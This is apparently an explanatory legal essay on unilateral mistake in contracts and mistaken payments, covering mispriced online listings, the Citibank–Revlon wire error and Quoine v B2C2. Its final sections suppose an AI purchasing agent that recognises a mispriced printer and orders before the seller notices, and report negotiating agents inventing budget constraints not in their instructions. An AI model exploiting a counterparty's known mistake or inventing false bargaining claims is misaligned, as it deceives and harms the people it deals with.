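The trial judge found that the buyer, Taylor, had not known about her mistake, and ordered her to go through with the sale. An appeal court took a different view of what Taylor knew and set the contract aside. A majority of Australia's High Court agreed. It held that a mistaken party can rescind a written contract if the other side knows of a serious mistake about a fundamental term, or of circumstances that point to one, and deliberately sets out to keep the mistaken party from discovering it.

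Singapore's Court of Appeal was reluctant to follow the Australian majority in two respects. The majority seemed to treat the contract as valid until the seller set it aside, even if the buyer knew about the mistake, whereas the Singapore judges would treat such a contract as void. They also doubted that the seller should have to show that the buyer deliberately tried to conceal the mistake, since consciously staying silent was bad enough.

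The Singapore view makes more sense for websites. A buyer who negotiates in person can keep the seller from noticing a mistake by changing the subject or rushing the signing, but someone who orders the $39.90 printer only has to click. If sellers had to prove active concealment, they would often lose to buyers who knew about the mistake.

### What is unsettled in England

English law clearly releases the seller from the contract if the buyer knew of the mistake. It is less clear whether the seller is also released when the buyer should have known but didn't. *Hartog* did not settle this, because the judge found that the buyer knew. The 1999 edition of *Chitty on Contracts*, a leading textbook, described the point as unclear.

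The strongest support for constructive knowledge comes from Mr Justice Mance in *OT Africa Line v Vickers* (1996). He said that a mistake can displace an apparent agreement if the other party "knew or ought reasonably to have known" of it. This could include a party who failed to make inquiries the situation called for, but only if there was some "real reason" to suppose there had been a mistake. Rajah relied on this when he held that constructive knowledge was enough, but the Court of Appeal read the same passage as a way of working out what a party actually knew. Yeo pointed out that Mance did not make clear whether the party must be aware of the "real reason" or whether it is enough that a reasonable person would have been aware of it.

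It is also doubtful whether English law has anything like Singapore's fallback in equity. In 2005, the Singapore judges could point to two recent English decisions that seemed to accept one. Three years later, in the dispute over the gas shipment, Mr Justice Aikens denied that English courts had any such equitable power over a known mistake of fact. If the same is true of mistakes about terms, an English seller can win only under the common law rule. That gives English judges a reason to stretch the rule to cover careless buyers. But a contract that fails under the common law rule is void, so stretching the rule would leave more innocent purchasers without rights to the goods they had paid for.

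The table shows how the rules would probably apply to four buyers of the $39.90 printer, assuming the seller met the other conditions for relief.

| The buyer | Singapore | US Restatement | Australia | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the price is a mistake | Void | Voidable | Voidable if the buyer also kept the seller from finding out | Void |
| Suspects a mistake and deliberately doesn't ask | Void or voidable | Voidable | Voidable on the same condition | Probably void |
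| Should have noticed but didn't | Binding | Voidable | Binding | Unsettled |
| Had no reason to notice | Binding | Voidable only if enforcement would be unconscionable | Binding | Binding |

### When is a low price probably a mistake?

All these tests depend partly on how suspicious the price is. A simple calculation with made-up figures helps show why a 99% discount is easy to judge and a smaller one may not be.

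Suppose that a buyer knows the normal price of a printer and sees it listed for much less, and that the only possible explanations are an error and a genuine sale. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then gives:

chance of error = listings with this discount by mistake ÷ all listings with this discount

If 1 listing in 10,000 shows a 99% price cut by mistake and 1 in 1,000,000 shows one because of a real sale, a million listings would include 100 errors and one real sale. A listing with a 99% cut, such as the $39.90 printer, would then have a 100/101 chance of being an error, or about 99%.

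If 1 listing in 100,000 shows a 50% cut by mistake and 1 in 100 shows one because of a real sale, a million listings will include 10 errors and 10,000 real sales. The chance that a given 50% cut is an error is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%, so a buyer who sees the printer at $1,995 has no reason to hesitate.

Errors are only ten times rarer at the smaller discount. Most of the change comes from real sales, which are 10,000 times more common. Shops often halve prices to clear stock, and they sometimes sell a product below cost to attract customers who will buy other things too. These "loss leaders" are meant to look surprisingly cheap.

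The difficult cases are in between. A price of $399 could be another misplaced decimal point or a loss leader. Suppose a million listings include 20 errors and 20 real sales at this discount, so the chance of an error is 50%. That chance would fall to about 9% if real sales were ten times more common, and rise to about 91% if they were ten times rarer. Neither buyers nor judges know these rates precisely, so two honest people could reach opposite conclusions about the same listing.

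Other evidence can matter as much as the price. Suppose that half of all erroneous listings have a garbled description like "55", but only one genuine sale in 1,000 does. Among the half-price listings, five errors and ten genuine sales would then have garbled descriptions, so seeing one raises the chance of an error from 0.1% to about 33%. Trade custom can have a similar effect. The hare-skin price was suspicious partly because sellers in that trade normally quoted per piece.

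Most of the evidence Donovan had suggested that the price was not a mistake. It was roughly a quarter below the prices of similar cars he had seen, but he had ordinary explanations for that. The car was worn, and a salesperson had told him that a Lexus dealer might charge less for a Jaguar than a Jaguar dealer would.

The calculation estimates only the chance that the price is wrong. A court needs other evidence, such as Chwee's messages, to judge whether the buyer realised this. Haste is an unreliable clue in the middle range, because people also hurry to buy genuine loss leaders before they sell out.

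Sellers can take advantage of this uncertainty too. If they could cancel any sale by saying the price was obviously too low, a shop could advertise a loss leader to bring in customers and then claim the price was an error. The California court guarded against this by requiring an honest mistake, and the Lexus dealer had good evidence of one. Its advertisements in several other newspapers that weekend had listed the $25,995 price with the right car.

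A buyer who sees a 50% chance of error doesn't know that the price is wrong, but has what Mance called a real reason to suppose a mistake. Asking the seller would usually resolve the doubt with little effort. The seller might then correct the price, but an honest buyer should be willing to accept that risk. In Singapore, a single phone call from a customer revealed the S$66 mistake.

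## When must money paid by mistake be returned?

Whether the recipient knew of the mistake matters less when the mistake is a payment. Even an honest recipient usually has to return the money. In *In Re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, quoted an 1873 New York ruling that a payer can recover a mistaken payment however negligent the payer was. Under the ordinary defence, called change of position, a recipient may keep the money if it has relied on the payment in a way that would make repayment unjust, for instance by spending the money on something it would not otherwise have bought.

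The cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb has relied on a similar rule in South Korean courts, suing to recover unjust gains after it distributed 620,000 bitcoins to users by mistake in February 2026. It later reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*). In August, a Seoul judge ordered the return of about 194 million won (roughly $125,000) from the sale of mistakenly credited bitcoin (홍, 2026, *법원 "오지급 비트코인 매각대금 돌려줘야"…빗썸 1심 승소*). By early November, Bithumb had won three such suits at first instance and was waiting for a ruling in another, worth about 500 million won (홍, 2026, *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목*).

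The rule is harder to apply when somebody owed the recipient the money anyway.

### Paying someone else's debt by mistake

Suppose the printer firm owes the seller $39,900 and the invoice is due today. The firm tells its bank to hold the payment back, but a clerk misses the message and pays. The seller has received what the firm owed it and has no reason to think anything went wrong. If the seller has to return the money, it must then collect the debt from the firm, which may be insolvent by then.

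American lawyers call the seller's defence "discharge for value". Section 14 of the first Restatement of Restitution, a 1937 summary of American case law, covers a third party's mistaken payment of a debt. The creditor may keep the money if it made no misrepresentation and had no notice of the mistake.

New York's highest court adopted the rule in *Banque Worms v BankAmerica International* (1991), on facts much like those of the printer example. Spedley Securities owed Banque Worms nearly $2 million, and Worms had demanded repayment. Just after midnight on the due date, Spedley told its bank, Security Pacific, to pay Worms. Three hours later it told the bank to pay a different creditor instead. The bank paid both, which left Spedley's account overdrawn. Worms refused to return the money, and the court let it keep the payment. The judges thought a creditor who receives money it is entitled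 to, without knowing of any error, should be able to treat the transfer as final.

### How an interest payment became $894 million

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders and agreed to repay it by September 2023. Citibank was the lenders' administrative agent, so it collected payments from Revlon and passed them on. On 11 August 2020 a few lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one. Revlon had to pay those lenders their interest up to that day, and for convenience it decided to pay all the lenders their interest, which came to $7.8 million.

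Citibank's payment software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal of about $894 million to an internal "wash account" so that it would stay in the bank. By default, Flexcube sent everything out by wire. To override this, staff had to tick three boxes, labelled "FRONT", "FUND" and "PRINCIPAL", and enter the wash account's number beside each.

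An employee of a contractor in India ticked only the third box. His manager checked the entry, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware approved it. Both believed that one box was enough. The first manager then saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. He clicked "YES" because the interest was supposed to be paid out. Citibank sent $894 million of its own money to 315 lenders.

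The same manager found the error the next morning during a routine comparison of credits and debits. His colleagues at first blamed the software. At about 2.25 p.m. Citibank began sending notices to ask for the principal back. Investment managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten managers, acting for 126 other lenders, kept about $500 million.

The ten managers had a lot to gain by keeping the money. Revlon was in such trouble that parts of the loan were trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so they had received the $500 million for claims worth perhaps $100 million to $150 million. Nine of them had also just authorised a lawsuit against Revlon and Citibank over an earlier refinancing. Their lawyers filed it at 2.06 p.m. on 12 August, about twenty minutes before the first notice went out. The complaint alleged that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion.

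### What the managers knew

Six of the ten managers learned of the extra money only when Citibank asked for it back. The other four noticed it earlier on 12 August. None of the ten called Citibank or Revlon to ask about it. At Allstate, an employee asked colleagues, "Could this be a mistake?" She later testified that she meant a mistake in the report that the funds had arrived. A fund administrator wrote to HPS, surprised to see a full repayment when Citibank's statement had mentioned only interest. Symphony told a custodian to record the money as a loan repayment. At Brigade, a debt manager messaged the firm's lawyer, "Revlon full paydown?", and saw Citibank's notice shortly afterwards.

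Judge Park (2022), concurring in *In re Citibank*, reproduced some of the most embarrassing messages, which came after the notices. Two employees joked about whoever had "fat fingered a $900mm erroneous payment", and one suggested the dog might have hit the keyboard. Someone else thought the money would make "a good bargaining chip" with Citibank and Revlon, and another employee wanted to "take the money and run".

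These messages make the managers look greedy, but they don't show that anyone knew of the mistake when the money arrived. If anything, the jokes read like the reaction of people who had only just heard about it.

### Why the lenders won at trial

Judge Jesse Furman, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled for the managers in February 2021. The lenders were Revlon's creditors, they had misled nobody, and each had received the exact amount of its outstanding loan and interest. Furman thought it might even be unreasonable for a lender in that position to suspect an error, because that would mean believing that one of the most sophisticated banks in the world had paid out nearly $1 billion by accident, which had never happened before.

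Furman also found innocent explanations for most of the oddities. Revlon had raised more than $800 million in May despite its troubles, and its main owner, the billionaire Ronald Perelman, had surprised lenders before by finding money for it. Revlon might also have wanted to get rid of creditors who were about to sue. If the managers had a duty to look into the payment, Furman thought they had met it, because some of them had checked that several of their funds had received full repayment.

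The exact match between the sums paid and the sums owed is weaker evidence of an intentional payment than it seems. Although it rules out a typing error in the amount, Citibank's staff had entered the transaction as a repayment of the whole loan, so any principal sent out would match the debt. The lenders didn't know how Flexcube worked, but they knew that Citibank kept a record of what Revlon owed each of them, and a bank with those figures could send those sums by accident.

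### The telephone call

The Second Circuit vacated Furman's ruling on 8 September 2022. All three judges agreed on the result. Judge Leval, writing for two of them, gave two reasons, either of which was enough to defeat the lenders' defence.

One was inquiry notice. If someone knows facts that would lead a prudent person to ask questions, and doesn't ask, the law treats that person as knowing what the answer would have been. The managers wanted the court to consider whether they should have known of the mistake, but Leval considered whether a prudent person would have checked, which requires less reason for suspicion. The facts have to suggest more than a bare possibility of error, but they needn't make an error probable.

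He listed four warning signs:

- Revlon had to give three business days' notice before repaying early, and Citibank then had to tell the lenders promptly. The lenders had heard nothing.
- The lenders believed that Revlon was deeply insolvent and could not have found nearly $1 billion.
- Revlon could have bought back much of its debt on the market for far less than the full price.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had offered to exchange some other notes so that the 2016 loan would not fall due early. It had no reason to do that if it was about to repay the loan.

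Furman had discounted the missing notice because the loan agreement did not define "promptly". On his reading, Citibank could have told the lenders several days after paying them. Leval thought this made the clause pointless, since lenders need advance warning to plan where to reinvest the money. He also drew the opposite conclusion to Furman's from the May refinancing, because Revlon had pledged some of its most valuable assets to get that money and so had less left to borrow against in August.

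Leval accepted that some facts suggested the payment was genuine. Citibank's statement had described the interest as "due", for example, which would have been true only if Revlon was also repaying principal. But even a reasonable belief that the payment was genuine would not protect the lenders if a prudent person would still have asked. An easy call to Citibank would have exposed the error. Even an employee who still thought the principal had stayed inside the bank would have revealed the mistake by saying so. The court therefore treated all ten managers as having notice, including the six who had not yet noticed the money.

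But the lenders had no selfish reason to call, because learning of the mistake would only have cost them the money sooner. Leval dealt with this problem by imagining a prudent investor who would suffer a loss if the payment proved to be a mistake, and who could avoid that loss by finding out in time.

It is unclear how suspicious this imaginary investor must be before it has to ask about a payment. A call that costs $100 in staff time is worth making if it has more than a 1 in 5 million chance of preventing a $500 million loss. By that arithmetic, lenders should query almost every large payment. Leval said that a prudent person can ignore remote suspicions, but he couldn't say exactly how remote. Four strong warning signs were enough here, but a case with only one would be much harder to predict.

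### Repayment three years early

Leval's other reason was that the principal wasn't due until 2023. In *Banque Worms*, the court had described the creditor as "entitled" to the money, and Leval found no sign that any of the New York precedents that court relied on involved a debt that wasn't yet due. Furman had rejected this argument because section 14 of the Restatement doesn't mention a requirement that the debt be due. Leval replied that the New York rule came from *Banque Worms* rather than the Restatement.

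He also thought the requirement suited the purpose of the rule, which is a convenient way to decide who bears a loss when neither party deserves to bear it more than the other. Revlon's lenders had bargained for a claim to repayment in 2023. They would still have exactly that if they returned the money, but would have far more if they kept it.

Park agreed that the lenders had notice of the mistake, but he would have decided the appeal on entitlement alone. He called it "a straightforward case that many smart people have grossly overcomplicated". In his view, discharge for value is a version of an older rule that protects a bona fide purchaser, meaning someone who pays for property in good faith without knowing that another person has a claim to it. The creditor is like a purchaser because it gives up the debt in exchange for the mistaken money.

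To do that, Park said, the creditor must be able to use setoff, cancelling one debt against another. Creditors can normally use setoff only for a debt that is already due. Otherwise a bank could seize a customer's deposits to pay off the thirty-year mortgage it had just given her. Revlon's loan was not yet due, so its lenders could not use setoff and had given nothing for Citibank's money.

Timing would matter in the printer example too. If the bank mistakenly pays the invoice on the due date, the seller can probably keep the $39,900. If the bank pays when the firm still has 90 days left, the seller has to return the money, even though the firm will owe the same sum when the invoice comes due.

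Leval, writing only for himself, also questioned whether the discharge-for-value rule covers purely accidental payments. The Restatement refers to a payment made in discharge of a debt, and nobody at Citibank had meant to discharge Revlon's debt. Park was wary of this idea because it would make courts examine the mental states of people who had paid by accident.

### The case for finality

The lenders' strongest argument was that payments need to be final. Banks move huge sums by wire, and creditors want to lend or invest the money again as soon as it arrives. New York's statute on wire transfers aims to make them fast and certain. If lenders have to check whether a borrower could have afforded to repay them, they may have to leave the money idle until they finish. The lenders also argued that banks would take more care if they had to bear the cost of their mistakes.

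The appeal judges replied that finality had never overridden every other concern. *Banque Worms* kept the general duty to return mistaken payments and protected only creditors who had no notice of the error. Park added that a mistake does no harm if the payer catches it before the recipient has relied on the money or given anything for it. The cost of recovering the money already gives banks a reason to be careful. That is plausible for Citibank, which spent two years in litigation while the disputed funds were frozen.

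Park's approach protects finality better than inquiry notice does. A lender can look up when its loan is due, and it normally gets a notice if the borrower decides to repay early. It is much harder to predict whether a court will later decide that a few odd facts should have prompted a phone call.

After Furman's ruling, and before the appeal was decided, banks that act as loan agents began adding clauses to new loan agreements that require lenders to return mistaken payments on demand. The clauses typically make lenders give up the discharge-for-value defence. Many also require a lender to assume that a payment is a mistake if it comes without a notice or doesn't match the amount in one.

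Lenders were willing to sign these clauses, which suggests that finality mattered less to them than the argument in court implied, though they may have thought such errors too rare to be worth negotiating over. The clauses are practical because an agent and its lenders already have a contract when the mistake happens, whereas a seller who mistypes a price on a website often has no earlier contract with the buyer.

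### Why is the threshold lower than for contracts?

*What Inquiring Minds Should Have Known*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye, points out that the Revlon lenders did not actually know the payment was an error. In Singapore, a seller who could not prove that the buyer actually knew the price was a mistake could not have had the contract declared void. The table compares the rules, leaving aside recipients who have changed their position.

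| The mistake | What the other side must have known for the mistaken party to succeed |
|---|---|
| Money paid to someone with no claim to it | Nothing |
| Another person's debt paid before it is due (New York) | Nothing |
| Another person's debt paid when it is due (New York) | Enough to make a prudent person ask |
| A misstated price (US Restatement) | Enough to give reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcement would be unconscionable anyway |
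| A misstated price (Singapore, common law) | That there was a mistake, or a suspicion deliberately left unchecked |

One justification for the difference is that a creditor usually has less to lose than a buyer. If a creditor returns a mistaken payment, it gets back its claim against the debtor. A buyer who loses a contract loses the bargain, and may have turned down other offers. This argument is weaker if the debtor has become insolvent. Revlon filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, before the appeal judges ruled, but its lenders had taken the risk of insolvency when they made the loan.

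Asking questions can also weaken a party's bargaining position. In the Belfast rent case, the landlord's surveyor was "very surprised" by W H Smith's offer of £775,000. Calling to check it would have revealed that he thought it was generous. Revlon's lenders, by contrast, could have asked Citibank what a payment was for without weakening their bargaining position. Under inquiry notice, the surveyor would have been less secure, because a reasonable belief that the offer was genuine would not have been enough.

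Neither justification fits the $39.90 printer very well. The buyer isn't negotiating with the seller, and if the seller cancels before delivery, the buyer gets the $399 back and can order elsewhere. The buyer loses only the bargain, much as the lenders lost only their windfall. The law could reasonably require a firm that regularly buys printers in bulk to ask about such a price.

Expecting this of ordinary shoppers would be harsher, because they may not know what a printer should cost and rarely have time to investigate everything they buy. The Singapore Court of Appeal also wanted to protect people who accept a price without questioning it, even carelessly. The higher threshold therefore seems justified for negotiated deals and for consumers, but hard to defend for a professional buyer when the seller can still cancel the order without causing any loss other than the bargain itself.

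### When keeping the money is a crime

In England, keeping a mistaken payment can also be theft, but only if the recipient is dishonest. Section 5(4) of the Theft Act 1968 applies when someone receives property by another person's mistake and has a legal duty to restore it or its value. The law of theft then treats the property as still belonging to the person entitled to get it back. In 1984 the Court of Appeal said the section could apply to a police officer whose employer had paid £74.74 too much into her bank account.

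Section 24A creates a separate offence of dishonestly failing to take reasonable steps to cancel a credit that the account holder knows or believes to be wrongful. A credit is wrongful only if it comes from theft, fraud, blackmail or stolen goods, so an ordinary bank error falls under section 5(4) instead. Someone who never notices the extra money has not stolen it but still owes it to the bank.

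## Whose knowledge counts when software makes the deal?

In the disputes over the S$66 printers and Revlon's loan, judges could read what people wrote when they saw the mistake. Software can close a deal with nobody watching, so a judge may have no one's thoughts from the time to examine. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided four to one in February 2020. The judges disagreed about whether a trading firm could keep a price about 250 times the market rate when no human had seen the trades.

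### A fallback price of 10 bitcoin

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market maker, constantly placing buy and sell orders so that other users would have someone to trade with. Its Quoter program set these orders using prices it collected from other exchanges.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to Quoter. The program lost its price feed and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alarm for such failures was off, so nobody got a warning. Over the next six days other traders used up the existing orders, and few new ones replaced them.

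Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. On 19 April the exchange's software valued their positions using the few offers that remained and flagged both customers as possibly unable to repay. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.

The best offers left came from B2C2, an English trading firm. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software, which set prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The software could not run without prices, so Boonen had given it a fallback, known as a "deep price". If there were too few orders, it would offer to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, compared with a market rate of about 0.04.

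The programs made 13 trades at or just below 10 bitcoin per ether. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,092 bitcoin. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had no check for this and sold some 3,000 bitcoin on its behalf.

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades that day. B2C2 sued, pointing out that filled orders were "irreversible" under Quoine's own terms. Quoine replied that its two customers had traded by mistake, so their contracts with B2C2 were void or voidable.

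### What the programmer knew

The majority readily found that contracts existed. A car park operator makes a contract when a driver puts money into its ticket machine, even if none of its staff know about the driver. B2C2 and the two customers had likewise chosen to deal through programs.

It was harder to say what B2C2 knew. Its software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. It could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the majority traced the trades back to him.

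The trial judge had reached the same answer by comparing the software with a kitchen blender. A court would look to the person who put in the ingredients and switched the blender on to find out what it was meant to do. Nobody operates trading software in that way, so the court looks to the person who wrote it.

Under the majority's test, a court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of that mistake. The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract forms, because the programmer or whoever is running the software might discover a mistake later and leave the program on to profit from it.

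*Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess* (Low and Mik 2019), a commentary on the trial decision, had compared this approach to expecting a programmer to be Nostradamus. The majority answered that programmers need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details, and design the program to exploit it.

Boonen had not done that. He had added the deep price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. He had lowered it twice, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that Boonen thought trades at that price were unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might happen. The judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. The email didn't help Quoine either, because it showed only what Boonen knew after the contracts had formed.

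### Was anyone mistaken about the price?

The majority also held that Pulsar and Tomita had made the wrong kind of mistake, which was to assume that the exchange would function properly. The trial judge had thought they were mistaken about a term, because they believed they would be trading at roughly the market price. But the exchange had placed orders for them to buy at the best available price, and those orders had worked as designed. The majority compared Pulsar and Tomita to Statoil, which meant to propose the sum it proposed but had calculated it from the wrong date.

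This seems right for an order with no price limit, because nobody had named an unintended price on Pulsar's behalf. If a bug had turned a bid of 0.04 bitcoin into a bid of 10, the mistake would have been about a term.

The ruling also means that the majority didn't strictly need the programmer test to reject the argument that the contracts were void. It assumed there had been a relevant mistake and applied the test anyway, partly because Singapore courts have not decided whether a mistake must be about a contract's terms to make the contract voidable under their separate power in equity. A later court may therefore have some room to revise the test.

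### What an honest trader would have seen

The dissenting judge was Jonathan Mance. English lawyers still debate his 1996 remark about a "real reason" to suppose a mistake. In this case, he agreed that the mistake was not about a term and that the contracts were not void. But he thought it was as fundamental as the mistake over the S$66 printers, and he would have let Quoine set the trades aside in equity.

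Mance asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. He considered the answer obvious, because B2C2 had given it in the email. In his view, the contract should be voidable if the only possible explanation was a serious error. Boonen testified that he had first considered an error on the exchange or in B2C2's own system. When he found no sign of either, he thought something incredible must have happened in the market. Mance doubted that Boonen could have believed this for more than a second, since B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing incredible had happened.

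Mance objected that the programmer test leaves out the evidence judges normally find most useful. The hare-skin price looked wrong because of how the trade priced skins and the state of the market at the time. Boonen programmed the deep price about ten months before the trades, so he could not have known the market conditions that night. As Mance read the test, Quoine could win only by showing that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades, which was impossible, or had known that every possible sale at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake.

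Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords." He didn't think people who trade through them agree to be bound by the results of an obvious malfunction.

A court could also have protected outsiders if the contracts had been voidable instead of void. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin to buyers on nine other exchanges.

One of Mance's comparisons is less convincing. In a 2004 English case, he held that a man who accidentally received a valuable number plate with a car he bought had to pay for the plate. But the plate was never part of that bargain, whereas 10 bitcoin was the price in B2C2's contracts.

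### Comparing the two tests

Suppose the firm that needs printers uses a simple script instead of an AI agent. The script orders ten as soon as the right model is listed below $4,000. It finds the $39.90 listing overnight and places the order. The next morning, an employee sees at once that the seller has misplaced the decimal point. The person who wrote the script was thinking of ordinary discounts, so the firm can keep its bargain under the majority's test, but the seller can cancel under Mance's.

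Mance's result seems better here. An employee who had placed the same order by hand would have known about the mistake, and the firm would have lost the bargain. It is hard to see why the firm should keep the bargain just because no employee saw the order. Mik and Low similarly wrote that automated traders can't be immune from the law of mistake. The majority's test also gives firms a reason not to check their orders before they go through, because anything they notice could count against them.

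Another problem is that the majority worded its test in two ways, which can lead to different results. Suppose the script buys anything listed at 95% below its normal price, and its programmer knows that most of these listings are errors but a few are real clearance sales. If a court asks whether *only* a mistaken seller would make such an offer, the programmer is safe. But the majority also said it is enough if the programmer foresaw that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it. This looser version would catch a script built to look for errors, and it is surely the more sensible one.

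The majority's best argument is that trades need to be final. The traders had given up the chance to review the terms before their programs committed them, and Mance's test would let them do so afterwards. A trader on an exchange may already have used the proceeds in other trades and needs to know that the first ones will stand. Quoine could also have reserved a power to cancel abnormal trades. It had posted a statement on its website about cancelling trades made at an "aberrant value", but it never told users that this changed their agreement, so the statement had no effect. Mance replied that parties could use their contracts to provide for most mistakes, but judges had developed the law of mistake anyway.

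Another worry is that judges applying Mance's test may find it hard to ignore what came out later. The tenant in the Centrovincial case also learned of the landlord's mistake almost immediately, and it kept the lower rent. Mance's test need not change that result, because the court would ask what a reasonable tenant would have thought on reading the letter, before the landlord phoned. Hindsight could still affect the outcome when a price is only twice what it should be, though it hardly matters when a price is 250 times too high.

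On the whole, Mance's test works better between a shop and an ordinary buyer, who have made no agreement about malfunctions. The majority's test is easier to defend on an exchange whose users have accepted that filled orders are final.

Cheong and Zou argue in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* that the law of mistake could not resolve the dispute and that legislatures should adapt the rules on unconscionable conduct to contracts made by algorithms. The trial judge found nothing improper in what B2C2 had done, so such a rule would have helped Quoine only if it let courts consider how harsh the result was, as the California court did in *Donovan*.

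### A program that can judge the price

The majority relied heavily on B2C2's software being deterministic. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Tan (2022) examines this gap in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*. Tan treats a neural network as deterministic if it has stopped learning, but as non-deterministic if it keeps adjusting itself after deployment, since it may then respond differently to the same input at different times.

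Today's AI agents don't fit this division well. An agent's language model usually stays fixed during use, so Tan would class it as deterministic. But it normally generates words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same request.

The majority looked to Boonen because he had chosen how his software would respond, so whether an AI agent's output repeats is probably the wrong question. The agent's response may not trace back to any such choice. Even with the randomness turned off, nobody at the company that developed the model would have decided what it should do about a $39.90 printer.

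*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reports an experiment in which two AI agents negotiated a software licence in 100 simulated sessions, with general goals but no script. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. The experiment didn't involve slips, but it suggests that an agent can adopt a tactic that nobody on its side had in mind, in which case a court that looked only for a human plan would not find one.

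Tan expected mistaken parties to find it very hard to prove actual knowledge, because people cannot see why a neural network produced a particular output. Language models have made such proof somewhat easier, because an agent can compare a price with those in other shops just before it orders and record its conclusion in words. Suppose the firm's agent writes in its log that the $39.90 price probably has a misplaced decimal point and that it will order before the seller notices, but nobody at the firm reads the log until the printers arrive.

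### Whose knowledge could count?

The model's developer is the least suitable candidate. Boonen was a director of B2C2, so treating his knowledge as the company's was natural. But the developer of a general-purpose model is usually outside the firm that uses it. Its engineers know that online prices are sometimes wrong, but not about the particular mistake in dispute.

The firm that set up the agent is a better candidate. If it told the agent to look for pricing errors and buy quickly, it planned to exploit mistakes and should lose even under the majority's test. But looking to the firm's knowledge doesn't help the seller if the firm only told the agent to find the best price.

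The employee who gave the instruction is like the person who puts the ingredients in the blender. If the agent reports its suspicion and the employee approves the order, both the employee and the firm have actual knowledge. But an employee who types "buy 10 printers at up to $4,000 each" and goes home knows nothing about the listing.

A court could instead treat the agent's assessment as the firm's knowledge, or ask what a reasonable buyer with the same information would have realised. The table shows whether the seller could escape the contract under each approach, assuming nobody reads the agent's log before the order goes through.

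| Whose knowledge counts | The agent spots the error and orders | The agent misses an obvious error | The firm told the agent to exploit errors, and it found this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | No | No | No |
| The firm that set up the agent | No | No | Yes |
| The employee who gave the instruction | No | No | Only if the employee knew of the plan |
| The agent itself | Yes | No | Yes |
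| A reasonable buyer with the same information | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Treating the agent's knowledge as the firm's

The law normally treats what a human agent knows about the transaction they are handling as the principal's knowledge. That is why Mark Yeow's brother could not enforce the order for 330 printers that Yeow had placed for him. If a purchasing clerk had noticed the misplaced decimal point and ordered anyway, the firm could not have claimed not to know about the mistake. It should not be better off because it gave the clerk's job to software that detected the same mistake.

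Ordinary agency law is hard to apply to software because it is about people and companies, and software is not a legal person. In *Contracts Formed by Software*, Ooi rejects the agency approach because it gives software unrealistic characteristics. Ooi would instead hold people to what their software communicates, unless the other side knows that the communication is a mistake. That works well when the other side is a person, but if it is also software, a court still has to decide what counts as the software's knowledge.

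Sartor (2018), in *Contracts in the Infosphere*, takes the opposite view, that autonomous contracting systems really have the beliefs and goals that matter to the contracts they make, so the rules for human agents should in principle apply to them.

A court doesn't have to settle that argument. Gervais and Nay point out that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and infer people's intentions from their behaviour. They propose treating an AI system's conduct as that of the person or company it acts for, without recognising the system as a legal person. In the printer example, a court would have to find only that the agent worked out that the price was wrong and ordered anyway, not that the agent is conscious or "really" believes anything.

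A court would still need to read the log carefully, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision. The model might also list a pricing error as one of five possible explanations and then find good evidence of a clearance sale. That mention should carry much less weight than a firm conclusion that the price is wrong. The agent's behaviour matters too. If it was told to buy ten printers and decided to buy 1,000, that would suggest it had noticed something wrong with the price, much as the size of the orders did in the S$66 case.

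Some firms will divide the work between several agents. One might compare prices and note the error while another places the order without seeing the note. Companies already have this problem when one employee knows something and another signs the contract. A firm should not be able to claim ignorance just by keeping the two agents apart, but a court might hesitate to treat the firm as knowing about the error if the note was one of thousands and had nothing to do with the second agent's task.

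The rule could also encourage firms to keep poor records. A firm might turn off the log or tell its agent never to comment on suspicious prices. If it did so to avoid finding out about mistakes, a court could treat this as wilful blindness. But firms may also delete logs to save money or protect privacy, and a seller would struggle to prove the real reason.

### What should the agent have noticed?

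An objective standard would avoid most of these problems, because the seller would not have to prove what the agent had worked out. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue for such standards across the law in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. In their view, the law sometimes requires proof of what a person actually knew or intended because this protects human freedom and avoids discouraging innocent behaviour. They argue that AI systems have no freedom to protect, so where the law would require a person to have knowledge, the people who design and use an AI system should be held to a standard of reasonableness instead. They also say that people should not be able to reduce their duties by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

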